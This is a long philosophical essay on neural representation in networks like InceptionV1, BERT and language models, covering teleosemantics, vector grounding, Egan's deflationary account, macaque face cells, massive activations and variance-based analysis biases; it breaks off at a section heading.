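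Harding's third criterion avoids this result because it refers to how good the output is. The sentence about John is grammatical, so BERT's output was wrong by the standard of the task, and treating "waltzes" as a noun would have improved it. But she stipulates the task, and a theory of content would have to explain what makes something a system's task.

Teleosemantic theories explain content by biological or similar functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, since hearts exist today because they pumped blood in earlier animals. A stopped heart still has that function but fails to perform it. Similarly, according to Ruth Millikan and others, a brain state can have the function of indicating horses even when a cow triggers it at night. In some versions, the relevant function belongs to the mechanisms that produce the state, and in others to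 those that use it.

Nicholas Shea, whose work is the basis for the tests of structural correspondence that Williams used, calls his theory varitel semantics. In Harding's summary, a system has a task function if it robustly produces some outcome and selection or learning has stabilised that behaviour. A component represents a property if it carries correlational information about the property and this information helps explain how the system performs its task function. The correlation must also hold for a single underlying reason, so that it extends to new cases.

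On this theory, we can reject the disjunctive reading of BERT's vectors. Further training stabilised BERT's judgements of grammar because they were mostly correct, and they were mostly correct because BERT could tell verbs from nouns. Treating "waltzes" as a verb after "danced" explains none of that success. The content is therefore *verb*, and BERT misrepresented "waltzes" in that case.

The theory helps less with the dog unit in InceptionV1. Training rewarded the network for naming what was in a picture, so if the unit fires on a fur coat and the network answers with a breed of dog, the network has failed at its task. But either the unit represents dogs and misrepresented the coat, or it correctly represented fur and the later layers were wrong to treat fur as a sign of a dog. The task only sets a standard for the network's output, so we need further evidence to decide which component made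 the error.

### Grounding a model trained on text

Most of Harding's examples concern properties of words, which are part of the model's input. It is harder to explain how a language model could represent cities or coconuts, which aren't part of its input. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this problem for programs that manipulate symbols. He compared them to someone who knows no Chinese and can't learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, because each entry leads only to more Chinese. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that the same problem arises for networks that compute with vectors.

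"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five meanings of "grounding". An internal state can be connected to things in the world (referential grounding), to the system's own senses and movements, to other words, to other speakers' usage, or to a body of stored knowledge. The paper argues that the problem concerns only the connection to the world. Its example is an implant that records everything a person senses and does throughout life. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of such recordings would link words to sights, sounds and movements. But it would never interact with the world directly, and would only continue records that people had produced, as a language model does. So sensory data isn't enough for reference, and the lack of it doesn't show that a text-only model fails to refer.

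Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that structural correspondence is not sufficient either, except perhaps for words like "and" and "or", whose meaning consists in their relations to other expressions. They argue that content also requires a causal and informational link to the world and the right kind of history. The link can be indirect. For example, people who see and use coconuts write about them, and the patterns in their writing carry information about coconuts to a model trained on it.

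The history is more difficult. As Harding reads Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, the model's task must itself involve the world, and recent fine-tuning methods encourage models to perform such tasks. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. If raters prefer true answers, training has selected internal states partly because they carry information about the world. Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* (2026) accepts that the connection to the world is the one that matters, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

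I think the argument is strongest for facts that raters can easily check. When raters can't easily check an answer, training rewards what people find convincing. A state that tracked what people find convincing would then explain the model's success better than one that tracked the truth.

### The same weights in two devices

If content depends on the task, two networks could be identical inside and still represent different things. For example, suppose a device receives two numbers between 0 and 1. A hidden unit subtracts the second from the first and applies a ReLU, and the device accepts the item if the result is above 0.3. In a packing shed, the first number comes from a camera that measures how red an apple is, and the second from a pad that measures how soft it is. The device sends accepted apples to the shops. In a bank, the numbers are an applicant's income and existing debts, taken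 from loan files and suitably scaled. The device passes accepted files on for approval.

An apple and a loan file with the same readings, (0.8, 0.2), both give the hidden unit an activation of 0.6. The weights, the distances between activations and the effects of any intervention are also the same in both cases. Suppose the apple is rotten at the core and the borrower repays the loan in full. On the second view, the hidden unit represents soundness in the shed and ability to repay in the bank, so the activation of 0.6 misrepresented the apple but correctly represented the borrower.

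All three of Harding's criteria give different results for the two devices. Even mutual information depends on the task, because we calculate it over the task's inputs. In the shed, the unit's activation carries information about whether apples are sound, but in the bank it doesn't, because there are no apples there.

On Shea's theory, content also depends on history. If engineers trained the two devices separately and happened to arrive at the same weights, the devices would have different contents, because training stabilised a different behaviour in each. But if the engineers trained only the fruit sorter and copied its weights into the bank's device, no learning or selection would have favoured that device's decisions about loans when the bank first used it. A theory that counts only learning and selection implies that the device's unit still represents apples or represents nothing, even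 though it already sorts the files as well as it ever will. We can avoid this odd result by stipulating the task, as Harding does, or by counting the bank's choice of the device as a kind of selection. Either way, content would depend on a decision that people made about the device.

Someone who thinks that internal relations fix content can reply that the weights have the same content in both applications. A calculator that works out 5 − 3 represents the same subtraction whether a shopkeeper is counting apples or a banker is counting pounds. Likewise, the hidden unit could represent that the first reading is well above the second, and the shed and the bank would use this for different purposes.

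I think this is right about what the devices share, and it is all an engineer would need to predict the next output. But it can't explain the mistake with the apple, because the first reading was well above the second and the unit represented that correctly. To explain why the device usually succeeds in the shed and why it failed this time, we have to mention that red, firm apples are usually sound and that this one wasn't. The shared content might be enough for a calculator, whose users supply the subject matter, but it leaves out what the shed's device gets right or wrong about apples.

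### Which stage of training sets a language model's task?

It is harder to say what a language model is for than what each of the two devices was for. A language model goes through several stages of training, then uses the same weights to answer medical questions and write detective stories. BERT first learned to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence followed another, and only later to judge grammar. GPT-3, another of Harding's examples, can perform a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Harding is unsure whether this counts as stabilising anything. She also notes that selection acts on whole models, because developers and users abandon the less successful ones.

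The choice of which success to explain matters most when different training stages reward different answers. Suppose a popular belief about a food is false. Repeating it is often the right answer when a model is trained to predict text, but it is an error if later training rewards accuracy. An internal state that tracks what people usually write about food would explain success in the first stage, and one that tracks the facts would explain success in the second. If one state tracks both to some extent, varitel semantics gives it a content only after we decide which success to explain.

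Fine-tuning often leaves earlier representations largely unchanged and changes how the model uses them, which complicates the view that the latest training stage sets the task. Laubrock fine-tuned models on datasets that differed only in whether they included 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about who had written news texts. The extra examples hardly affected how well probes could tell human from AI texts using activations at the text's own token positions. With them, however, the models' answers improved for newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became worse than chance for chat messages. For the chat messages, the answers followed the output of a probe trained to recognise AI writing from the base model's activations for news.

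The models seem to have come to rely on something that goes with AI authorship in the news and with human authorship in chats. If the task set by the 2,000 examples is to recognise AI writing in general, the internal state represents AI authorship and misrepresents the chats. If the task is only to recognise AI writing in the news, the chats fall outside it and the state has misrepresented nothing. Alternatively, pretraining may already have given the state some content about style, which the fine-tuned models then used as a sign of AI authorship. Researchers could use probes and interventions to learn more about that style, but not to establish which task determines what the state represents.

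## The view that content is the investigator's description

If probes and interventions can't establish which task fixes a state's content, perhaps nothing fixes it. On the third view, a researcher who knows how a network works and which conditions in the world its activations correlate with already has the whole explanation, and content is a convenient way of describing it.

### Egan's deflationary account

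Frances Egan defends this view for the cognitive sciences in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*. She thinks vehicles are real but their content depends partly on the theorist's purposes. Her simplest example is an adding machine. One mapping picks out the physical states that matter to how the machine works, and another assigns numbers to them. When the machine is in the states we call 2 and 3, it goes into the state we call 5. The states cause one another whether or not anyone assigns them numbers. Egan treats patterns of activation in a network's hidden units similarly, as real causes that count as representations once a theory assigns them contents.

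Her "theory proper" has three parts: the mathematical function that the system computes, the algorithms and structures that compute it, and the facts about which outside conditions normally accompany which internal states. She argues that together they fully explain why the system succeeds at its task and why it sometimes fails. Contents such as *edge* or *face* belong to a "gloss" on the theory. The gloss connects the mathematics to the ability that researchers set out to explain, such as seeing what is where. It also helps them keep track of the information in a system and can stand in for parts of a theory they haven't yet worked out.

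Philosophers have long argued about what is represented by the brain state that makes a frog lash out its tongue. Defenders of teleosemantics have variously proposed flies, frog food, and small dark moving things. Egan thinks the choice depends on what we want to explain. *Fly* suits an account of the frog's role in its environment, while *small dark moving thing* suits an account of how its visual system works. In a comment on her Brains Blog precis of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, she adds that *food* suits an account of how the process helps the frog survive.

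On this view, the facts still rule out most contents, and theorists choose among the rest according to their purposes. Egan points out, for example, that we could interpret a system's states as share prices only if the states tracked the market, which would require some causal connection with it.

For the dog unit in InceptionV1, the theory proper would include the weights, the function from pixels to the unit's activation, and how that activation varies with dogs, fur and textures in ordinary photographs. Because the activation varies with several properties, the investigator picks one as the unit's content. An investigator explaining how the network distinguishes breeds might choose *dog*, while one explaining why it misclassifies coats as dogs might choose *fur*. On this view, once the measurements cover both the inside of the network and the unit's correlations with the world, there is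 no further fact about what the unit represents.

Orlandi's (2026) review of Egan's book, *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, finds the argument from the frog unpersuasive. We may be unable to say exactly what an animal's neurons represent, but it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that their content depends entirely on our interests. Orlandi adds that some attributions are better than others because of how and where the mechanism operates. Egan could accept this, since it is why we can't interpret the dog unit as a truck detector. The disagreement is about *dog* and *fur*, which both fit how and where the unit operates. Orlandi is right that there could still be a fact about which is correct, but doesn't explain what would make it correct.

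### Using the world as a model of the network

Andrew Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, gives a more detailed account of why scientists talk about representation. Suppose someone finds an unfamiliar computer on a beach. If they think of its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logic gates, they can use logic to work out how the machine behaves. Researchers studying the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of the heavens, similarly describe a pin that slides in a slot in terms of the Moon's uneven motion. This description helps them model the gears, and it would help even if philosophers decided that the gears didn't really represent the Moon.

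Richmond thinks that neuroscientists use the environment to model the brain in the same way. Outside the brain, an object's simple visual features are related to whether it is a face. If the brain goes from states that correlate with those features to a state that correlates with faces, the relation outside is a rough model of the process inside. Researchers can then look for intermediate steps, such as edges and shapes, and use the relations among them to model the process in more detail.

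On this account, we should describe the dog unit by whichever content gives us the better causal model. The relation between a head's two orientations and the head itself is a good model of the unit's mirrored pathways, whereas nothing about fur would lead us to expect those pathways. So *dog head* is the better description for someone studying the wiring, even if *fur* helps predict some of the network's mistakes.

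On this view, misrepresentation is a kind of idealisation. Mineralogists call a crystal imperfect when it doesn't fit the standard form for its mineral, and usually leave the imperfection out of their models. Likewise, we can treat a response to a non-face as an error and leave it out of a model of face recognition. If the errors are informative, as when people see faces in electrical outlets, we can model them too.

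Richmond's claim is weaker than Egan's in one respect. He argues that we can understand how scientists use the concept of representation without a theory of how representation relates the brain to the world, but he doesn't deny that this relation is real. Someone who holds the second view could therefore accept much of his account and still hold that there is a fact about what the dog unit represents.

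### Is there one correct way to divide up a network?

Egan holds that the investigator assigns content but treats the vehicles as part of the system. An explanatory pluralist goes further and holds that no single way of dividing a network is the true one, because different divisions serve different explanations.

Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, give an example in which two neurons respond to two properties, X and Y:

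n₁ = ½X + ½Y and n₂ = ½X − ½Y.

If X is 6 and Y is 4, the neurons' activities are 5 and 1. We can't work out X or Y from either activity alone, but the two activities add up to X and differ by Y. We can describe the pair equally well as two neurons that each respond to a mixture of X and Y, or as two directions that each track one property.

Hacohen and Vishne use such cases to argue that content depends on the researcher. They discuss a 2013 experiment in which monkeys watched moving red and green dots and had to judge either the colour or the motion. The same population of neurons carried information about both at once, along roughly perpendicular directions. They argue that whatever represents colour, as such, represents only colour, so one population state can represent both properties only relative to a researcher's choice of focus. But we could treat the two directions as separate vehicles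 with one content each, which would require no such choice. This is harder to do for the dog unit, because dogs and fur both raise its activation along a single direction.

A different problem arises if researchers need content to find the vehicles. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, observe that neuroscientists usually start with a variable, such as the onset of a cue, and look for neural signals that correlate with it. As they learn more, they may revise both the content and the vehicle, for instance by switching from single cells to a whole population. Mace and Roskies conclude that Egan can't keep content outside the theory while remaining a realist about vehicles. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, similarly worries that if content helps to identify a computation, and content is a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too.

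The philosopher William Bechtel makes a similar argument, and Egan replies that content guides the search but is not part of the result. In her view, once neuroscientists know which places a cell in a rat's hippocampus responds to, and how the cell affects the rat's behaviour, they add nothing of theoretical importance by saying that it represents those places. The reply works well for single units in an artificial network, which anyone can identify from the network's code without saying what they represent. It is less convincing for a direction that a researcher found by training a probe for *noun*. The researcher can write that direction down as a list of numbers, but chose it from countless others because of the content they had in mind.

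That doesn't establish pluralism, because the network's own operations give reason to prefer some divisions over others. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the units are better candidates for the real parts than an arbitrary rotation of them. The main channel of a language model leaves more room for choice, but later layers still respond more strongly to some directions than to others, and a decomposition that ignored this would make worse predictions. Pluralism is most plausible where two decompositions predict the network's behaviour equally well.

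### Chang and Tsao's face cells

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) tries to show that content sometimes belongs in the theory proper. Heemskerk accepts two conditions from Egan's work. Content must be essential, meaning that scientists tell internal states apart partly by their contents and that a change in content would change the system itself. It must also be naturalistic, meaning that it is determined by facts about the system rather than by the convenience of the people who study it. Heemskerk thinks that content meets both conditions in Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaques.

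Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces. They used principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements that vary most across the faces, and kept the first 25 components for shape. The first of these combined changes in the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. Another 25 components described appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin, so each face became a list of 50 numbers. The researchers used software to generate new faces with random values for all 50, and recorded how strongly individual cells fired in response to each face. From the faces that made a cell fire, they calculated the cell's axis, a list of its sensitivities to the 50 components. On average, a cell encoded about six of them.

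In Chang and Tsao's model, a cell's response depends on the dot product of the face and the cell's axis, the same calculation that gives the activation of a direction. Suppose a face is described by two numbers, 2 for shape and 3 for appearance. A cell with the axis (1, 0) gives 2 and responds only to shape, while a cell with the axis (0, 1) gives 3 and responds only to appearance. Shape cells were more common in the middle face patches of the macaque brain and appearance cells in the anterior patch, though both areas contained some of each. Chang and Tsao accurately reconstructed the faces the monkeys saw, and reported that about 200 cells were enough to decode any human face.

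Heemskerk argues that content is essential here because both kinds of cell compute the same function, a dot product, and both kinds occur in both places. They differ in that one encodes shape and the other appearance. Their axes contain different numbers, but the cells' responses to faces determine those numbers, and no mathematical principle does. Heemskerk also imagines that all faces become flat and each starts to emit a distinctive sound, which the shape cells somehow encode. Either the monkey would stop recognising faces or its brain would have to recognise them in a different way, so a change in content would change the system.

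On this argument, the content is naturalistic because the brain itself limits what a cell can represent. Earlier areas must be able to detect the property, and later areas must be able to decode it from the cell's firing. A researcher might extract more from the firing than the brain can, but the surplus isn't content. Chang and Tsao hypothesised that later areas decode shape linearly, though Heemskerk acknowledges that this needs further testing. In the study, "shape" is a technical term for particular arrangements of landmarks. *Face* has no such definition, and Heemskerk concedes that it is only a gloss.

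The study does show that the words "dot product" alone can't explain face recognition. But Egan never claimed they could, since her theory proper includes correlations with outside conditions. Heemskerk replies that those correlations include too much, because faces also correlate with hands, which play no part in recognising faces. Limits on encoding and decoding do exclude the hands, but those limits are facts about the mechanism, so Egan could include them in her theory too. She would then have everything Heemskerk uses to explain the monkey's success, without adding that the cells are *about* shape.

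The argument that content is essential is weaker for artificial networks. Their units also compute dot products, with the weights as the axis, but we can read the weights directly and tell any two units apart without mentioning the world. Chang and Tsao had no list of weights for their cells, so they had to describe each cell by its responses to faces. Heemskerk's limits on content apply better to artificial networks, because researchers can inspect every later layer, even though they don't yet know how those layers decode most properties. By the same standard, though, *dog* is a gloss until someone replaces it with a precise set of image measurements.

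Language models are a harder case. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, points out that current systems mostly learn from texts and photographs produced by people, so they lack direct causal relations with the world. If content can include only what the system can detect in its input, we need a further argument to show that a text-only model's content extends beyond the text.

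### Can a label be wrong when every measurement is right?

Suppose two researchers agree about every activation and weight in InceptionV1, and about how the network responds to every photograph and intervention. One labels a unit "dog" and says it misfires on fur coats, while the other labels it "fur" and says it responds to them correctly.

If internal relations fix content, at least one of the researchers is wrong, and they have missed evidence in their own measurements of which label fits the unit's place in the network. If content depends on use and task, one of them may be wrong because of something their measurements don't record, such as which successes training rewarded. They would need to investigate the network's history, and even that might not settle the matter. On Egan's view, neither is wrong, because internal states have accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss. The researchers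 have sorted the same responses into successes and errors differently because they have different purposes.

On Egan's view, a label can still mislead. Anyone who reads "dog" will expect the unit not to fire when there is no dog, but it also fires on fur coats. The researchers already know this and could add a note to the label. "Dog, but also fires on fur coats" is as good for predicting what the network will do as "fur, including the fur on dogs". Someone who holds the second view will say we still need to ask which responses are mistakes. For Egan, that question has no answer until we say what we want the label for.

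## Does the size of an activation show what matters?

Olah and colleagues looked at the photographs that activated the dog unit most strongly to find out what it responds to. This makes sense because a unit adds up the signals it receives, so a photograph that shows a snout, two eyes and an ear will usually activate it more than one that shows only an ear. The photograph with more features also shows the dog more clearly. Within a single unit or direction, a stronger activation therefore often indicates that the labeled property is more clearly present.

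A stronger activation doesn't always mean stronger evidence that the image contains what the unit detects. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every pixel value doubles every activation, so a brighter copy of a photograph activates the dog unit more strongly even though it shows the same dog. A strong activation can also support the wrong label, since a fur coat that fills the frame might activate the dog unit more than a dog in the distance.

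### Comparing different units

Size is a much worse guide when we compare one unit with another. In the earlier example of units A and B, suppose we multiply B's incoming weights by 20, along with its bias (the constant it adds to its sum), and divide its outgoing weight by 20. Since

ReLU(20z) = 20 ReLU(z),

B's activation is now 20 times as large for every input, and the smaller outgoing weight exactly compensates.

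| | A's activation | B's activation | Weight from B | B's contribution | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First photograph, before | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| First photograph, after | 4.0 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Second photograph, before | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Second photograph, after | 4.0 | 50 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

Before the rescaling, A was eight times as active as B on the first photograph. Now B is two and a half times as active as A, and B's variance has risen from 1.0 to 400, but the network gives the same output for every input. We can rescale each unit by its own factor, so we could put the active units of a ReLU layer in any order of size without changing what the network does. B's contribution doesn't change, which makes contributions a better guide to influence than activations.

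Rescaling also changes the distances between activation vectors. Suppose a third photograph originally produces the vector (6.0, 0.5). Before the rescaling, the second and third photographs are both 2.0 away from the first. Afterward, the second is 40 away and the third is still 2.0 away. Someone who thinks that distances fix content must either accept that the network now represents something different, although it behaves identically, or choose a measure that rescaling doesn't affect, such as the distance between contributions. That measure is consistent with their view because it uses the outgoing weights, which are also inside the network, but then activations alone don't fix the content.

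Most training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Networks that compute the same function but scale their units differently can incur different penalties, so training doesn't choose the scale of each unit at random. The size of an activation therefore depends partly on the penalty, and we can't read it as a measure of how much the unit matters to the task.

### Massive activations in language models

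A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps an activation vector for each token, and each layer adds to that vector. In 2024, Mingjie Sun, Xinlei Chen, Zico Kolter and Zhuang Liu drew attention to "massive activations", a few entries in the vectors of a few tokens that exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude. These tokens are almost always the first in the text or delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. Other researchers had noticed unusually large entries in GPT-2 by 2021.

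Massive activations at the start of a text hardly depend on which token comes first. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of seven models in first position and found that over 98 per cent produced massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens did so. The same tokens rarely produced them later in a text.

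The explanation in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* begins with the fact that these models read from left to right. The first token can receive information only from itself, so the early attention layers apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This pushes its vector h towards a particular direction s. An early feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, then produces an output in a few entries of roughly

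λ(s · h)²,

where λ is unusually large. Because of the square, a projection eight times as large produces an output 64 times as large. Later layers only add to the vector, so the huge values persist until a block near the end adds similar values with the opposite sign.

This derivation assumes that, for these tokens, a smooth relative of the ReLU inside the block leaves its inputs almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked six models and found that only Llama 2 7B came close to meeting this assumption. They traced massive activations to a single entry of the vector that enters the block. In Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model, this is entry 894. For the first token of one random sequence, this entry was 8.8 and every other entry was below 2 in size, while massive activations in this model can reach about 400. When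 Mao and colleagues fed the block vectors of random numbers, which correspond to no text, massive activations appeared if the largest number was in entry 894 but not if it was in entry 0 or entry 1742.

The two accounts disagree about which weights are responsible, but in both, the output grows with the square of a much smaller signal. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that once the massive activations appear in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the text.

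### From huge values to a constant

Before each attention or feed-forward block, these models normalise the vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. Suppose that two tokens have the four-entry vectors (1000, 500, 1, −2) and (2000, 1000, −3, 1). After normalisation, they are approximately

(1.789, 0.894, 0.002, −0.004) and (1.789, 0.894, −0.003, 0.001).

The two large entries keep their ratio of 2 to 1, and the small entries that distinguished the tokens have shrunk almost to zero. The original vectors still contain those small entries, but the next block receives nearly the same input for both tokens. Sun and colleagues found this in Llama 2 7B, where tokens with massive activations had different vectors before the early block but almost the same direction after it.

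This near-constant vector helps to explain attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever they mean. For each token, each head in an attention layer computes a query and compares it with keys computed from that token and the earlier ones. The head turns the matches into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to mix information from those tokens. A token with massive activations has almost the same key in every text. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens are closer to that key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so most of the weight goes to the first token. According to Sun and colleagues, this gives the head a default place to put attention and biases some heads towards nearby words.

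In Llama 3.2 1B, the first token received 89 per cent of the attention in the layer after the massive activations appeared, averaged over heads and ten sentences. When Mao and colleagues overwrote entry 894 for that token with a sufficiently negative number, the massive activations disappeared and the token's share of attention fell to about 46 per cent.

That experiment fits the claim by Shi, Wang and colleagues that massive activations cause attention sinks, at least in models that are already trained. But a model can develop sinks without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with seven billion weights from scratch, changing one part of the recipe at a time. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and the sink ratio measures how widespread attention sinks are.

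| Change to the standard recipe | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Without weight decay, the largest activation more than tripled and the model became slightly worse. With extra normalisation, the largest activation fell by 86 per cent, the model became slightly better, and the sink ratio stayed nearly the same. The size of the largest activation in these models therefore reflects how they were trained, but is a very poor guide to how well they predict text.

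### Necessary but uninformative

Massive activations can still be essential to a model that has learned to rely on them. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models that combine ordinary attention with a variant that needs less computation. Deleting only the four largest massive activations at the input to each ordinary attention layer reduced mean accuracy on a set of benchmarks by 21.9 to 63.6 per cent, depending on the model.

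Removing part of a vector can be harmless. Shi, Wang and colleagues blanked a tenth of the entries in the first token's vector before it entered the later attention layers of Qwen3-4B, choosing the entries that the normalisation step amplifies most. The average score on five tests rose slightly, from 64.4 to 64.9. It fell to 37.9 when they blanked the whole vector, but reached 62.2 when they fine-tuned the model with the whole vector blanked. The later layers had come to depend on the vector, but with more training they could do nearly as well without it.

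The two-unit example shows how a value can be necessary without being informative. Unit A has an activation of 4.0 on both photographs. If we set it to zero, the outputs fall from 1.4 and 5.4 to 1.0 and 5.0. If we set it to its mean, which is also 4.0, nothing changes. If A is 4.0 for every input, its activation carries no information about the input, and the network uses it as a constant. An experimenter who only tried setting it to zero would find a large, causally important activation and might start looking for what it represents.

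Massive activations are close to this case. Shi, Wang and colleagues cite the 2024 work's suggestion that these activations act like bias terms. They aren't perfectly constant, because they distinguish the first token and some delimiters from the rest of the text. The label *first token or delimiter* is much better supported than any label about the text's meaning. So a large activation that affects the output may still carry almost no information about what the text says.

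### A property that accounts for little variance

Variance seems to avoid this problem, since a constant has none. Perhaps the properties that account for most of a layer's variance matter most. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this idea in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using networks they trained to compute several properties at once.

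In their first experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two independent properties. The easy property was the value of one input. The hard property was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1, or in symbols,

easy = A, hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2.

The remaining inputs were noise. After training, the network reported both properties perfectly on inputs it had never seen. The researchers then examined the last layer before the output, from which a single linear step produces each answer. Both properties therefore played the same role in that layer, however differently the network had computed them.

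To measure how much of the layer's variance a property explains, they used the property's value to predict the activation vector by linear regression. If h is the vector with its mean subtracted and ĥ is the prediction, the share explained is

R² = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h‖²).

Measuring how much of the variance in activations a property explains reverses the direction of a probe, which predicts the property from the activations. A small invented layer shows why the two methods can disagree. Suppose one unit is +3 when an easy property is present and −3 when it is absent, and a second unit is +1 or −1 according to a hard property. If all four combinations are equally common, the units' variances are 9 and 1, so the easy property explains 90 per cent of the total variance and the hard one 10 per cent. Yet both properties can be predicted without error from the signs of the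 two units.

The gap was larger in the trained networks, where the easy property explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only around 5 per cent. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and applies the results to neuroscience. More single units carried information about the easy property than about the hard one, and even those that carried information about the hard one usually varied more with the easy one. The network learned the easy property almost at once, but the variance that property explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was improving on the hard one.

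The network used the small signal in its computation. For each property, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the activation vectors predicted for its presence and absence, and added or subtracted multiples of that difference. They could reverse the network's answer about either property for every test input. Its answers about the other property didn't change, except when they made extremely large changes for the hard property. Reversing the hard answer took a smaller change than reversing the easy one. The same is true of the invented layer, where reversing the hard answer takes a push of just over 1, compared with just over 3 for the easy answer.

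### What standard analyses miss

Researchers often simplify a layer with principal components analysis, which puts the directions of greatest variance first. In a plot of the first two components, the network's activations formed two clusters that matched the easy property, and the hard property had no visible effect. With only these two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy property but at chance on the hard one. It took at least four components to raise accuracy on the hard property above chance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on more easy properties, the hard one moved to later components.

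Similarity analysis has the same weakness. In the invented layer, two inputs are 2 apart if they differ only in the hard property, 6 apart if they differ only in the easy one, and about 6.3 apart if they differ in both. For the same pairs, a layer with only the easy unit gives distances of 0, 6 and 6, and a layer with only the hard unit gives 2, 0 and 2. Although the full layer contains both units, its distances correlate at 0.998 with the easy layer's and at −0.44 with the hard layer's.

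Trained networks gave similar results. Those that computed both properties looked very similar to those that computed only the easy one, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. In another comparison, networks that had learned the same hard tasks looked less like one another than like networks that had learned only easy tasks from the same inputs. The researchers found much the same pattern when they measured the angle between vectors instead of the distance. This is a problem for Laakso and Cottrell's method, because a high correlation between two networks may show only that both represent the same dominant property.

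The same concern applies to sparse autoencoders. Their training penalises squared errors in the reconstructed vector, so reproducing a high-variance signal reduces the loss more than reproducing a low-variance one. An autoencoder that left out the hard unit in our invented layer would still capture 90 per cent of the variance.

### Why the hard property explains so little

The order of learning causes part of the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard property first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, though the easy property still explained more variance. Properties present in 10 per cent of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. The researchers suggest that the network learns common properties earlier because it gets more practice with them.

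The other cause is that a network can compute a non-linear property in several ways. For example, to compute whether exactly one of X and Y is true, one network might first compute "X or Y" and "X and Y", then compute whether only the first is true. Another might compute "X but not Y" and "Y but not X", then compute whether either is true. Both get the right answer, but their intermediate activations differ. Much of the activity involved in computing a hard property may therefore reflect these intermediate steps, and a regression on the final answer alone doesn't count that activity.

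To include this activity, the researchers gave each combination of the relevant inputs its own label (16 labels for four binary inputs) and measured how much variance the labels explained together. The gap remained when the network had learned both properties at the same time. When it had learned the hard property first, the gap disappeared, and for some hard properties it slightly reversed.

The easy property doesn't always explain more variance. When simple networks were trained with Adam, a common training method, and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the hard property explained slightly more. In one type of image classifier, shape explained more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, a property explained more variance near the output if it came earlier in the model's answer,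 and having more possible values seemed to have the same effect. So we can't correct the measurements by assuming that a low-variance signal must be a hard one. These results come from small networks trained on artificial tasks, although Lampinen and colleagues cite compatible results from larger image classifiers trained on photographs.

### Are these differences really biases?

One objection is that the variance reflects real differences between the properties, so calling it a bias is misleading. The network computes them differently, and a smaller disturbance can change its answer about the harder property. Variance can also affect later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a network's activations, using a label that both properties predicted equally well. When both properties were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easier one.

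In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this objection, but they are concerned with the conclusions researchers draw. Even if the differences are real, principal components and similarity analysis will direct attention to only some of the properties that a system computes. I think this is right. Variance is useful evidence of how robust a signal is and what a later network is likely to learn from it, but poor evidence of how much the present network needs it, because a network that lost its 5 per cent signal would fail half of its task.

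Giving every direction equal weight, regardless of its variance, would bring in a lot of irrelevant variation, because the simple network has only two outputs and so at most two dimensions of the layer can affect its answers directly. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of the system's behaviour and then checking which signals cause each part of it. For the simple network, this would quickly show that the dominant signal can't explain the answers about the hard property. It is much harder for a language model, because nobody has a complete list of the properties it computes.

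## Can relational structure alone identify what a unit represents?

Distances between activation vectors may not reveal a property that accounts for little variance. A network's weights also have a relational structure, which researchers can measure without running the network. To test the view that relations inside a network determine what its units represent, Lässig shuffled the units of trained digit classifiers and then tried to work out from the weights alone which digit each unit represented.

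### Lässig's shuffled digit classifiers

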